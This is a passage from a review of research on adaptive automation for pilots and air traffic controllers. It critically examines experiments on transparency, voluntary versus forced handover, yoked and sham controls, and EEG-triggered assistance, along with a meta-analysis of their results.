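The US Army has tested similar design choices with pilots. For *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a simulation much like the one in Singh and colleagues' study, the pilots handled warning lights, radio calls, tracking and fuel at the same time. An assistant could automate any of the four tasks, but it performed them only at about the level of a novice or slightly better, so handing over everything was not always wise.

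The assistant used a model that gives a workload score to each of the 192 possible combinations of tasks, because the researchers considered it technically infeasible for now to measure the pilots' state. Because the computer had the script of the session, it could also calculate workload five seconds ahead. When the score crossed an upper limit, the assistant chose the task whose automation should bring the most relief. When the score fell below a lower limit, it chose a task to give back.

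Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handover.

- With the transparent display, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let the pilot adjust to some extent how the assistant made its decisions. With the opaque display, the pilot saw only a row of switches.
- In voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the pilot decided. In forced handover, the assistant made the change itself and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it.

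The researchers combined ten measures of workload, ten of situation awareness and a set of trust measures into overall tests. The table shows effect sizes as eta squared, which here is the share of variation, from 0 to 1, associated with a factor after excluding other sources such as differences between pilots. The interaction shows how far the effect of the display depended on the kind of handover. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

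| Outcome | Display | Handover | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35 (p = 0.002) | 0.07 (p = 0.205) | 0.29 (p = 0.006) |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 (p = 0.005) | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.012) |
| Trust | 0.11 (p = 0.098) | 0.34 (p = 0.002) | 0.10 (p = 0.131) |

Vogl and colleagues expected transparency to lower workload and improve awareness, but they concluded that it raised workload and that the opaque display was better for awareness. They also concluded that voluntary handover improved awareness and trust. They recommend an opaque display with voluntary handover as the default. Pilots would get explanations in training or on request, and the assistant would force a handover only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision.

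### What the averages show

The case for voluntary handover is fairly good, but the case against transparency is much weaker than the effect sizes suggest, because several averages in the same report favor transparency. The table below shows some of them. The researchers had reversed the sign of some scores, and the table restores the original signs, so higher numbers mean better performance on multitasking, warning lights and radio calls.

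| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, rated afterwards (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload, rated during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights, score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio calls, score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
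| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Pilots' own ratings of workload barely differed between the displays. When the ten workload measures were tested separately, transparency significantly affected only multitasking efficiency (effect size 0.92) and the warning lights (0.46). Vogl and colleagues write that transparency made both worse, but by their own averages both were better with the transparent display, so either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong.

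The statistics may explain the mix-up. Before the overall test, the researchers condensed the ten measures into seven scores using principal components analysis, which merges measures that rise and fall together. The sign of such a score is arbitrary, so researchers have to check whether a high value means high or low workload. The overall test is reasonable evidence that the display made a difference, but it doesn't show in which direction.

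The claim about awareness has a similar problem. The researchers credit the opaque display with helping pilots both understand the situation and foresee what came next. Pilots did understand the situation somewhat better with that display, but they were much better at foreseeing what came next with the transparent one, averaging 0.63 against 0.29.

Pilots scored higher on understanding when handover was voluntary, averaging 0.84 against 0.64 when it was forced. The researchers measured this by freezing the task from time to time and asking, for example, which tasks had been automated during the previous round. People who approve each change themselves will naturally remember the changes better. This is still valuable, because an operator who doesn't know which tasks are his may leave one undone, but it is weaker evidence that he understands the rest of the flight. When handover was forced,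 pilots were slightly better at reporting the immediate state of the display, such as which lights were on.

Radio calls went much better when handover was voluntary (effect size 0.65). Pilots may have chosen to keep the radio automated for longer, in which case the automation would account for part of the gain.

The trust result rests mostly on pilots spending less time watching the automated fuel task when handover was voluntary, which the researchers interpreted as trust. Questionnaire ratings of trust hardly differed between voluntary and forced handover. Under forced handover, the assistant could return the fuel task at any moment without asking, which gave pilots a good reason to keep watching that had little to do with trust. Watching the automation less also isn't necessarily an improvement when it performs like a novice.

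### Why an explanation might cost more than it saves

The experiment doesn't establish whether transparency raised workload, but the mechanism that Vogl and colleagues propose is plausible. Pilots have to read the explanation while also watching the warning lights and fuel gauges. The study's panel also let pilots adjust how the assistant made its decisions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra information from that of the extra task.

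In FOCUS, a tablet showed pilots their heart rate and explained what the assistant was doing, but none of them found the heart rate display useful. One pilot watched it at first but stopped once the assistant began helping. The others said they never looked at the assistant's controls during the exercises because the emergency took all their attention. CODA's controllers likewise wanted short notices, with the details elsewhere.

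But an explanation can also save work by sparing the operator from working out what the machine is doing. A panel that shows workload approaching a limit lets the pilot prepare for a change, which would fit the better foresight in the Army experiment. The fit is loose, because one of the foresight questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. Whether an explanation helps probably depends on timing, since the same sentence may help a pilot in cruise and hinder one during a lightning strike.

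It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to flight. The participants were real pilots, and pilots have to divide their attention in any cockpit. But the four tasks were largely unrelated, each session lasted ten minutes and nobody was in danger. In an aircraft, speed, height, fuel and radio calls are connected, so an explanation of one change can help the pilot understand several others. Pilots would also have months to get used to a panel, so reading it should take less attention.

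The assistant's estimate of workload was also unusually good because it came from a computer that had the experiment's script. A real state-adaptive assistant will often be wrong, which strengthens the case for asking first. It may also strengthen the case for explanation, since the pilot needs some way to tell a good offer from a bad one. The forced handover in the experiment came with no warning and no veto, which is harsher than most designers would choose. CODA's strongest mode includes both a warning and a veto, and the experiment did not test anything like it.

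### Letting the operator choose

A system could go beyond asking for consent and let the operator start every change, which is called adaptable automation. An earlier experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Under Different Levels of Environmental Stress* (Sauer, Kao and Wastell, 2012), compared this with two adaptive systems. In it, 36 people ran a simulated, highly automated industrial process, both in quiet and in loud noise. One group set the level of automation themselves. For another, the level changed in response to events in the process, and for the third, in response to their own performance.

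No group clearly performed best. People who chose their own level of automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the others. This might be because they could tell from a change in automation how they were doing, but the experiment did not isolate the reason.

With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. Neither adaptive system used physiological signals, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for an assistant that senses operator state. But adaptable automation needs no sensors or classifier. If it works about as well and people feel better using it, designers who want to build something more complicated need to show that it has an advantage.

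The usual reason for letting the assistant start a change in the level of automation is that a busy operator has no time to choose. Veyrié and colleagues call CODA a hybrid because the assistant starts the change, but the controller can approve it, refuse it or take the work back. The controller doesn't have to manage the level of automation all day, but must still decide on each proposal.

The case for letting an assistant start helping without being asked seems strongest when the pilot is startled. Pilots in the FOCUS trial could switch each kind of support on and off, but the controls were on the tablet that they reported not looking at. A startled pilot may not ask for help until the emergency is over.

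## Testing whether the timing of help matters

Controllers who work with an adaptive assistant may do better than controllers who work alone only because they have fewer chores. An assistant that took over chores at random moments would also leave them with fewer. So if a trial compares an adaptive assistant with no assistant and finds an improvement, the help was useful, but measuring the controllers' state to time that help may have added nothing.

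A third condition can separate these explanations. It gives people the same amount of help as the adaptive assistant, but at random times. The total effect then splits into two parts:

adaptive help − no help = (randomly timed help − no help) + (adaptive help − randomly timed help)

The first bracket is the value of getting that much help at arbitrary moments. The second is the value of choosing when to give it, and only this part counts in favour of adaptation.

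As an invented example, suppose controllers miss 20 routine entries an hour when they work alone, 14 with randomly timed help and 12 with adaptive help. The adaptive assistant prevents eight omissions an hour, but randomly timed help would have prevented six of them, so adaptation accounts for two. Without the random condition, researchers would attribute all eight to adaptation.

The first bracket can also be negative, because every transfer of a task takes some attention. If randomly timed help raised the omissions to 24 and adaptive help brought them back to 20, good timing would prevent four omissions an hour, but the operator would still make as many as with no help. A developer therefore needs both the second bracket and the total to be positive.

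Detecting a timing effect also takes many participants, because the number a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. In the first example, timing accounts for a quarter of the assistant's total benefit, so detecting the timing effect would take about sixteen times as many people as detecting the total benefit, if results vary equally in both comparisons.

Even a large second bracket doesn't show that the sensors were useful. If heavy traffic makes controllers struggle, an assistant that only counts aircraft would also beat random timing. To measure what the sensors add, researchers would have to split the bracket again and compare help triggered by operator state with help triggered by the task. Singh and colleagues' estimates from recordings suggest that sensors may add fairly little to task data.

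### What each comparison rules out

Researchers have compared adaptive help with several alternatives. Each one rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Comparison | What people get | What it rules out if adaptive help does better |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | No help | The operator would have done as well alone |
| Static automation | Help that is always on, or starts at a fixed time | A simpler system would have done as well |
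| Random timing | The same amount of help at arbitrary times | Any help of that amount would have done |
| Yoked control | The same sequence of help as a partner in the adaptive group | The pattern of switching was responsible |
| Help on request | Help when the operator asks for it | The operator could have chosen the moments as well |
| Sham adaptation | A false claim that the system adapts | Belief in the assistant was responsible |

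Static automation is the obvious comparison when evaluating an adaptive product, but it is a poor test of timing because the amount of help usually differs too. Suppose a static assistant handles the transponder codes for a whole hour, while an adaptive one handles them for twenty minutes. If controllers do better with the adaptive assistant, that may be because it left them with more to do and kept them alert.

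A yoked control is stricter. If the assistant takes over one controller's chores at minutes 3, 9 and 14, it also takes over her partner's at the same times, whatever state he is in. Both get the same number of takeovers, with the same lengths and the same gaps between them.

But yoking can hide some of the benefit of adaptation. If both controllers work through the same scripted traffic, they will be busy at roughly the same times, so a schedule of help adapted to one will suit the other fairly well. The comparison then measures only what adapting to the individual adds to a schedule that already fits the task. That may be the right measure for judging physiological sensors, but it is too strict a test of adaptive automation in general.

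### Borrowing another person's schedule

Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, ran a yoked experiment at Old Dominion University. He had good reason to suspect that switching alone might help, because six pilots in an earlier experiment he reviews tracked a target better when control passed between them and the automation in 15-second cycles than in cycles of 30 or 60 seconds. An adaptive system that switches often could therefore improve performance for reasons unrelated to the pilot's state.

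Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while they counted occasional high tones among low ones. The computer could take over the steering. For the twelve students in the adaptive group, the timing depended on the EEG engagement index, which is meant to rise with mental effort. Every two seconds, the computer averaged the index over the previous 20 seconds and compared it with the student's resting level.

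Each student did two 16-minute sessions. In one, the computer took over steering from students in the adaptive group when their index was above its resting level and gave it back when the index fell below that level. In the other, it did the reverse, so it left busy students to steer and took over from disengaged ones. The reversed rule was a check on the index, because using it backwards should have made things worse if it measured anything relevant.

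Twelve yoked students each got the exact schedule of a partner in the adaptive group. The last twelve got random schedules with a similar number of switches.

| Average over both sessions | Adaptive | Yoked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0–100) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Size of the brain's response to the high tones | 3.08 | 2.09 | 2.14 |

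The brain response in the last row is the P300, a change in the EEG roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare target. It tends to shrink when another task takes up attention, so the larger response in the adaptive group suggests that those students had more attention to spare. This is some evidence that the difference in workload was more than a matter of opinion.

The averages understate the effect because the adaptive group spent half its time under the reversed rule. Under the sensible rule, the adaptive group's tracking error was significantly lower than in any other combination of group and session, and its P300 was about twice as large as in the yoked and random groups.

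The size of the workload effect is harder to establish. Prinzel reports that the adaptive group rated its workload at 72.5 with the sensible rule and 87.7 with the reversed one. Those ratings average about 80, but he gives the group's overall average as 63.7. The two ratings match the averages for all three groups combined. If the yoked and random groups rated their two sessions about equally, the adaptive group's ratings would have been roughly 41 with the sensible rule and 86 with the reversed one.

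That would be an enormous effect for timing alone. The ratings of 88 in the other groups are also strangely high for steering a circle and counting tones, since the Army aviators in the experiment by Vogl and colleagues gave average ratings of about 61 while handling four tasks at once. Each group had only twelve students, so the direction of Prinzel's result deserves more confidence than its size.

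No student steered by hand throughout, so the experiment measured only the second bracket of the equation, not the first. Students did better with adaptive timing than with arbitrary timing, but they might have done as well or better with no automation.

The sensible rule also switched the steering about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. That may be tolerable when the whole task is to keep a circle on a cross, but it would be unworkable for managing flights. The controllers who helped design CODA thought a controller should have 10 or 15 seconds just to veto a single change.

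A 2007 experiment included the missing condition, randomly timed help. Participants carried out a simulated mission with uninhabited aircraft while a neural network used their physiological signals to detect high and low workload in real time. They performed better when the network triggered the help than when help came at random times or not at all. In the equation, the total effect and the second bracket were both positive.

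The experiment also tested whether help should begin at the level of difficulty that each operator found hard or at the group's average. Performance improved more with the individual level. This fits with the poor results of many workload classifiers on people they weren't trained on, and it suggests that an assistant should be calibrated to its user even if that takes time.

These two experiments are good evidence that physiological signals can improve the timing of help, but neither compared those signals with a trigger based on the task. In the uninhabited-aircraft experiment, the researchers controlled how difficult the mission was, so a program that tracked the difficulty might have triggered help at many of the same moments without any electrodes.

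### Two kinds of help that arrived together

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) compared adaptive help with static help and with manual work. Sixteen young adults ran five-minute reconnaissance missions with one simulated aircraft and one ground robot. They identified targets seen from the aircraft, dealt with the robot whenever it stopped, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that changed position.

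The help was a program that identified the aircraft's targets. In static missions, it started halfway through. In adaptive missions, whether it started depended on the participant's performance rather than physiology. It started at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map.

| Average result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
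| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive help gave the best results on all three measures, although its advantage over static help on the situation questions was not statistically significant. The paper reports the gain in noticing changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another, but its averages give a gain of about 35%. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that adaptation had a benefit beyond that of automation itself.

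But noticing the map changes was hard, so nearly everyone fell below the threshold. The adaptive help started for all sixteen people both times they flew the more demanding mission. In the less demanding mission, it didn't start for three people the first time and one person the second. So 60 of the 64 adaptive missions had the same help as the static missions, starting at the same moment.

The other four missions cannot explain the gap, since the researchers got the same statistical results when they excluded the people whose help had not started. In the remaining missions, adaptive and static help were identical in kind and timing, yet people noticed more changes and reported less workload when the help was "adaptive".

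Something other than timing must have caused the difference between adaptive and static help. Chance is possible, but it is a weak explanation for the difference in workload ratings, which had a p-value below 0.001. The order of the missions should not matter much either, because the researchers varied it between participants. Perhaps participants formed different beliefs about the two conditions, but the paper gives no direct evidence of this. Whatever the cause, the experiment supports automating target identification in a busy mission and provides almost no evidence about when to do it.

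The researchers could have tested the idea properly by setting a threshold that about half the participants would fail. They could then have given each participant in a yoked group the same decision as a partner, regardless of how many changes the yoked participant had noticed.

### Asking for help or having it triggered

People usually have some idea of how busy they are, so operators who can press a button for help may choose the moments as well as a classifier using physiological signals does. If so, a button could replace the electrodes at lower cost. Sauer and colleagues' experiment could not settle this, because neither of their adaptive systems used physiological signals.

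*Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* (Christensen and Estepp, 2013) compared giving operators help in response to their physiological signals, giving them the same help when they pressed a button, and giving them none. The help consisted of automation and on-screen cues. Participants controlled several remotely piloted aircraft in a simulator on three days within one week. The study measured success by the proportion of targets they successfully engaged.

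Performance did not differ significantly between the conditions on the first two days, but on the third it was highest with physiological activation. In another account of a multi-drone simulation, also with three sessions and the same three conditions, requested help was slightly ahead of both alternatives in the first session, but physiological activation had overtaken it by the third. The two accounts are similar enough that they may cover the same data, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

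"Coadaptive" in the title means that the operator and the system adjust to each other. The system kept adapting during the week, and the operators had time to get used to receiving help without asking for it. If this explains the result, a single-session experiment could easily miss the benefit of a state-adaptive assistant. Most of the trials described so far lasted an hour or two.

The result also has less favorable explanations. An advantage on one day out of three is weak evidence, even if it appeared on the day when researchers would most expect it. Physiological activation might also have given people more help by the third day than they thought to ask for. In that case, the amount of help mattered rather than its timing, and a yoked group would have shown the same improvement. Researchers could freeze the system after the first day and see whether performance still improved, which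 would show whether the person or the system had learned.

Christensen and Estepp regard it as an advantage that people can change their brain activity and the system can respond continuously. But an operator might learn, perhaps without noticing, to produce the pattern that brings help. The signal would then work more as a way to call for help than as a measure of workload. That might be fine for performance, but a yoked partner can't call for help this way, so the comparison would mix the value of good timing with the value of being in control.

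### When nothing adapts

People might also do better with an adaptive assistant because they believe it helps. Medical researchers control for this effect by giving some patients an inactive pill. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did the equivalent for adaptive AI by describing a system that did not exist.

In their first online experiment, the researchers recruited 369 people to unscramble words and analysed the results of 255. They told one group that the puzzles' difficulty would not adapt, a second that it would adapt to their mistakes, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotion through the webcam and adjust the puzzles to their stress. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

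Both sham systems seemed real to their users. The webcam group reported that the puzzles had adapted to their stress, and both groups reported that the puzzles had adapted to their performance. The group told that the system responded to their mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than the control group had, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam group did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, at 71% in the control group, 71% in the group given the mistake-based story and 68% in the webcam group.

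Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people for the second experiment and analysed data from 75. Each person solved puzzles both with the webcam story and with no adaptation. This time the story raised people's expectations. They predicted about 24 correct answers out of 40 with the supposed AI and 21 without it, and afterwards they also rated their performance higher with it. They solved 61% of the puzzles in both conditions. They rated their workload higher with the sham AI, at 72 against 67, but the difference was not significant.

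People whose expectations rose more with the sham AI also tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28). Higher expectations may have helped them, but the correlation does not establish that, because nobody assigned people different expectations.

An obvious remedy is to tell participants that the system may be bad. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried this in a laboratory in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They analysed data from 64 people who had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. The researchers told about half of the participants that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users, and told the others that it had made both worse and was unreliable and risky.

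The warning made little difference, as both groups expected to do better with the AI and still thought afterwards that they had. The researchers then gave the negative description to another group online and analysed 90 responses. Those who had to prove they understood the description no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they were still mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance.

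The laboratory experiment also found a small effect on behaviour. When people thought the AI was on, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average and were correct 90.1% of the time, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when they thought it was off. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough to decide. In that model, people with the sham AI gathered evidence faster and waited for slightly more of it before answering. Their workload ratings and skin conductance did not change.

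In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students each clicked 675 times on targets of different sizes and at different distances. They used an ordinary computer mouse with no support, with "predictive AI", and with a "biosensor" that supposedly adjusted the cursor to their pulse and sweating. Both kinds of support were fake. To make them believable, the researchers staged a minor error while connecting to the AI and asked the students to take off their wristwatches so as not to disturb the sensor.

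Participants again expected to do better with both kinds of AI. Their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability did not change. The sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so von Felten and colleagues could easily have missed one as small as the seven-millisecond effect in the letter experiment.

A placebo effect therefore seems most likely to distort what people expect of an assistant and how well they think they did with it. It is much less likely to distort measured performance or, more surprisingly, workload ratings, which did not change significantly in any of these experiments. Belief in adaptation would be a weak explanation for the large workload difference Prinzel found, especially as his yoked students also wore electrodes and saw the steering switch back and forth.

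But the participants were solving puzzles, identifying letters or clicking on targets, with little at stake. Pilots who believe that an assistant is watching over them might behave differently, for example by taking on more work or checking their instruments less often. And a sham system that does nothing makes none of the visible changes that could strengthen people's belief in a real one.

Researchers can control for belief and timing together with little extra effort. They can fit all participants with the same sensors and tell them, truthfully, that the assistant may respond to their own signals or follow a recording of someone else's. They then reveal which version each person had only at the end. If the staff running the sessions don't know the assignments either, they can't reveal them by accident.

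### Controls that recent trials left out

Studies still often lack such controls. Singh and colleagues' live test in 2026 did not include randomly timed or yoked help, and neither did the simulator test of Air-Guardian, the MIT system that takes over when a pilot looks in the wrong place. Either control would have shown how much of the improvement came from good timing.

Leaving out these conditions can be reasonable. The five pilots who tried FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots, were helping its designers find faults, so a yoked group would have wasted scarce pilots. Randomly timed help is also hard to justify in a real aircraft, where it could take a task away at a dangerous moment. In a simulator, though, these conditions mainly require time and participants, and developers have few other ways to show that the sensors are responsible for a benefit.

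Alternatively, each pilot could act as their own control, flying one session with help triggered by their own state and another with help timed by a schedule recorded from a different pilot, in random order. This design needs fewer pilots because it removes much of the variation between people. However, pilots may carry habits from one session into the next, and anything they learn about the adaptive assistant over several days would be difficult to undo.

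### Lower workload and safety

Many trials use rated workload as a main measure of success. Even when a well-controlled trial shows that good timing lowers this rating, the operator may be no safer.

A lower workload rating isn't always an improvement, partly because underload causes mistakes too. A drop from 60 to 40 is good if it brings an overloaded operator to a comfortable level, but it may not be on a quiet night shift. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the ratings unless they also know how performance varies with workload on that task.

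Lower workload also doesn't always come with better performance. Prinzel describes an experiment with nine people in which 15-second switching gave the best tracking but the highest workload ratings, because people did better by working harder. In Singh and colleagues' test, the learned agent brought the lowest workload ratings but more fuel failures than the simple rule. If an assistant makes someone feel less busy because they have stopped attending to the fuel, it has made the flight more dangerous.

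The most serious gap concerns what happens when the assistant fails. Lower workload may bring the poorer recovery that the 2014 meta-analysis found in laboratory studies. Adaptive help is supposed to reduce this problem by regularly returning work to the operator, but ratings collected while everything is working cannot be used to tell whether it does.

Accidents are too rare to count in a trial. If controllers made a serious error in 2% of simulated shifts and an assistant halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 shifts with the assistant and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. The timing experiments whose size is known had twelve or sixteen people in each condition.

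Researchers can instead stage the failures by switching the assistant off without warning, after several sessions, while it is handling several tasks. They would then measure how long the operator took to notice, which tasks went undone and whether any aircraft came too close to each other. A yoked group would face the same failure with the same tasks outstanding, so any difference in recovery would come from how well the earlier help had fitted the operator. Neither Prinzel nor Parasuraman and colleagues included such a failure.

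## Results with pilots and air traffic controllers

On average, experiments with adaptive automation have found moderate gains in performance and a somewhat larger drop in workload. Trials with pilots and controllers of assistants that respond to brain measurements are small, and their results are mixed. Pilots made more errors with one assistant than with a paper checklist. Four controllers had less stress and fatigue with another assistant, CODA, but no significant change in workload.

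### The average of 35 studies

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation from a search that ran from 2000 to August 2025. Each study compared it with either static automation or manual work. To put the results on one scale, Johnson used Hedges' g, which expresses an improvement in units of the usual spread between people:

g = J × improvement / standard deviation

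J is a correction slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 controllers with an adaptive assistant rate their workload at 52 on average, and 20 without it rate theirs at 60, with a standard deviation of 16 in both groups. The improvement is 8 points, or half a standard deviation. For 40 people J is 0.98, so g is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49.

| Outcome | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person with adaptive help outdoes |
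|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but without figures | 66% |

The last column is calculated from g, assuming scores form a bell curve, and 50% would mean no effect. The average gains are real but modest. People did their main task faster or more accurately in only about half of the studies, and adaptive help often made little difference when workload was low. Laboratory studies could seldom measure accidents, so the safety result is based on substitutes such as situation awareness scores and responses to staged failures. The low end of the interval for safety is 0.05, which would be too small a benefit to matter.

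The intervals describe the average over many systems, and the next system could do much better or worse. To judge by how much, a designer would need to know how widely results varied across the 35 studies. Johnson's method included the standard measures of this variation, but the paper reports no values for them.

The averages are also hard to check. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a coincidence if different numbers of studies measured each outcome, so the figures are probably rough. The paper does not list the 35 studies, and its reference list has only 22 entries, several of them theory or reviews. Two studies that Johnson cites as evidence on workload are missing from the list.

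The comparison is a larger problem for anyone interested in adaptation, because neither manual work nor static automation isolates the effect of timing. Johnson also counted adaptable systems, in which the user changes the level of automation, alongside adaptive ones. The pooled figures therefore do not measure how much of the benefit came from the machine adapting at the right moment. In the 2009 experiment with uninhabited vehicles, for example, adaptive and static help were identical in nearly every mission, yet a meta-analysis would credit the difference in results to adaptation.

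Johnson reports that systems triggered by operator state had the strongest gains, followed by those triggered by events, while those triggered by performance had the smallest and least consistent gains. This isn't good evidence for state-adaptive assistants, because Johnson gives no effect sizes for the three kinds of trigger and calls for the study-level data that a proper analysis would need. Even with those numbers, the trigger might not explain the difference, since an experimenter who fits people with electrodes may also choose harder tasks or more useful help.

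Only two of the studies tested whether operators keep their skills, by measuring how well they did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between people who had worked with adaptive support and those who had worked with static support. The other found a slight decline after adaptive support.

### Controllers wearing electrodes

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) applied this approach in a realistic air traffic control environment nearly a decade before CODA, in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*. They estimated workload from brain activity recorded from the scalp and used that estimate to switch on the automation. Two of the researchers, Gianluca Borghini and Stefano Bonelli, later worked on CODA, so the two projects are not fully independent sources of evidence.

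Another European project, MINIMA, addressed the opposite problem, a controller with too little to do. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes its trial with 15 controllers from Italy's air traffic service in November 2017. The trial simulated a possible future for the airspace around an airport, in which computers on the ground and in the aircraft jointly set arrival routes and the controller watched for the occasional conflict or emergency. Each scenario lasted 45 minutes and included about 100 aircraft.

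MINIMA used EEG to estimate the controller's vigilance, or alertness over a long watch. When vigilance dropped, the system could guide the controller's attention or give the controller tasks that it would otherwise have automated. CODA's published rule does not include a similar response to low vigilance.

Each controller worked one scenario with the adaptation and one without. This comparison shows whether the system as a whole helps, but not whether adapting to the controller is the reason, since a simple timer that handed over a task every few minutes might keep people just as alert.

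The EEG vigilance score both triggered the adaptation and served as one of the main measures of success, which makes a good score hard to interpret. If the software misread the muscle activity of someone working as alertness, giving controllers something to do would raise the score without making them more alert. The other measures are better suited to judging the system because they don't depend on the electrodes. They included how soon controllers looked at relevant events, the share of time without conflicts, and controllers' ratings of their own workload.

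### A cockpit guide driven by brain measurements

*AdaptiveCoPilot* used the same kind of measure to judge an assistant for pilots, and also counted errors. The two gave different answers.

Eight licensed pilots aged 23 to 61 took part. Five flew small aircraft for recreation, two were fighter pilots and flight instructors, and one flew Black Hawk helicopters. Each pilot went through nine preflight procedures three times in a virtual-reality Black Hawk cockpit. One time they had only a checklist and an alarm for errors. Another time they also got hints in a randomly chosen format (text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing at the right control). In the adaptive condition, a language model chose the hints' format and amount of detail.

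The model based its choice on blood oxygen levels in the front of the brain, the current task and where the pilot was looking. A classifier separately rated the load on the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as too low, optimal or too high. Overloaded pilots got mainly the pointing hand, while underloaded pilots got more detail in several formats at once to keep them engaged.

The random condition, a useful control that many trials lack, accounted for the format of the hints but not their timing. In both conditions with hints, a hint appeared if ten seconds had passed since the last correct action and the pilot had not begun another. Neither condition used the brain measurements to decide when to give a hint.

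| Outcome | Adaptive hints compared with the checklist alone | Adaptive hints compared with random formats |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of optimal working-memory load | 2.0 times as high | 4.0 times as high |
| Odds of optimal perceptual load | 4.1 times as high | 0.66 times as high |
| Odds of optimal attentional load | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Errors | 55% more | No significant difference |
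| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The working-memory result shows why the random condition was worth including. On the logarithmic scale that the analysis used, the benefit of adaptive hints over the checklist splits into two parts:

0.69 = −0.71 + 1.39 (with rounding)

The effect of adaptive hints can be split into the effect of getting hints in random formats and the added effect of choosing the format well. Hints in random formats roughly halved the odds of optimal load, but adapting the format more than reversed that drop. For perception, random formats did best overall, especially when pilots had to look at something and confirm it, but adaptive hints did better when pilots had to enter data.

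These results are less certain than their tiny p-values make them look. The classifier produced ten ratings a second, each based on ten seconds of data, so consecutive ratings were nearly identical. Judging by the small standard errors, the analysis seems to have treated thousands of ratings as independent observations, although they came from at most eight people. Technical problems also made some brain recordings from two pilots unusable.

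As in MINIMA, the researchers evaluated the assistant using the same measurements that guided it. Only errors and completion time didn't depend on the sensors, and neither improved significantly. Pilots made significantly more errors with adaptive hints than with the checklist alone (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that pilots may have relied on the hints and concentrated less. The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 and 0.40).

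The researchers interviewed 13 pilots, including five who had not taken part in the measured trial, and quote a lot of praise. One pilot said "the system knew exactly when to give me the next step". But the hints were timed by the same ten-second rule as in the random condition. The pilot may have meant that the hints were relevant, or may have credited the assistant with an ability it didn't have, as people did in the experiments with sham adaptation.

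The group included novices and experts, but the researchers compared them only through interviews. Experienced pilots consulted during the design expected repeated visual prompts to become redundant for people who know the procedure. That is plausible, but the measured trial had too few pilots to show whether novices benefit more.

### CODA's final simulation

CODA's final test used working air traffic controllers and moved whole flights between the controller and the assistant. Bonelli reports that four controllers, recruited through the international federation of controllers' associations, took part in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. They worked with a realistic radar display while people playing the pilots spoke to them by radio.

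The simulation used three patterns of traffic. In the first, traffic built up gradually, which tested whether CODA could help as workload rose. The second began busy and became quieter, so that the researchers could watch controllers recover. The third had two sharp peaks separated by moderate traffic and tested how well CODA kept up with sudden changes. Sudden peaks are hard for this design because CODA was to propose each flight two to five minutes before it entered the sector, so it had to predict a peak to be of much use during it.

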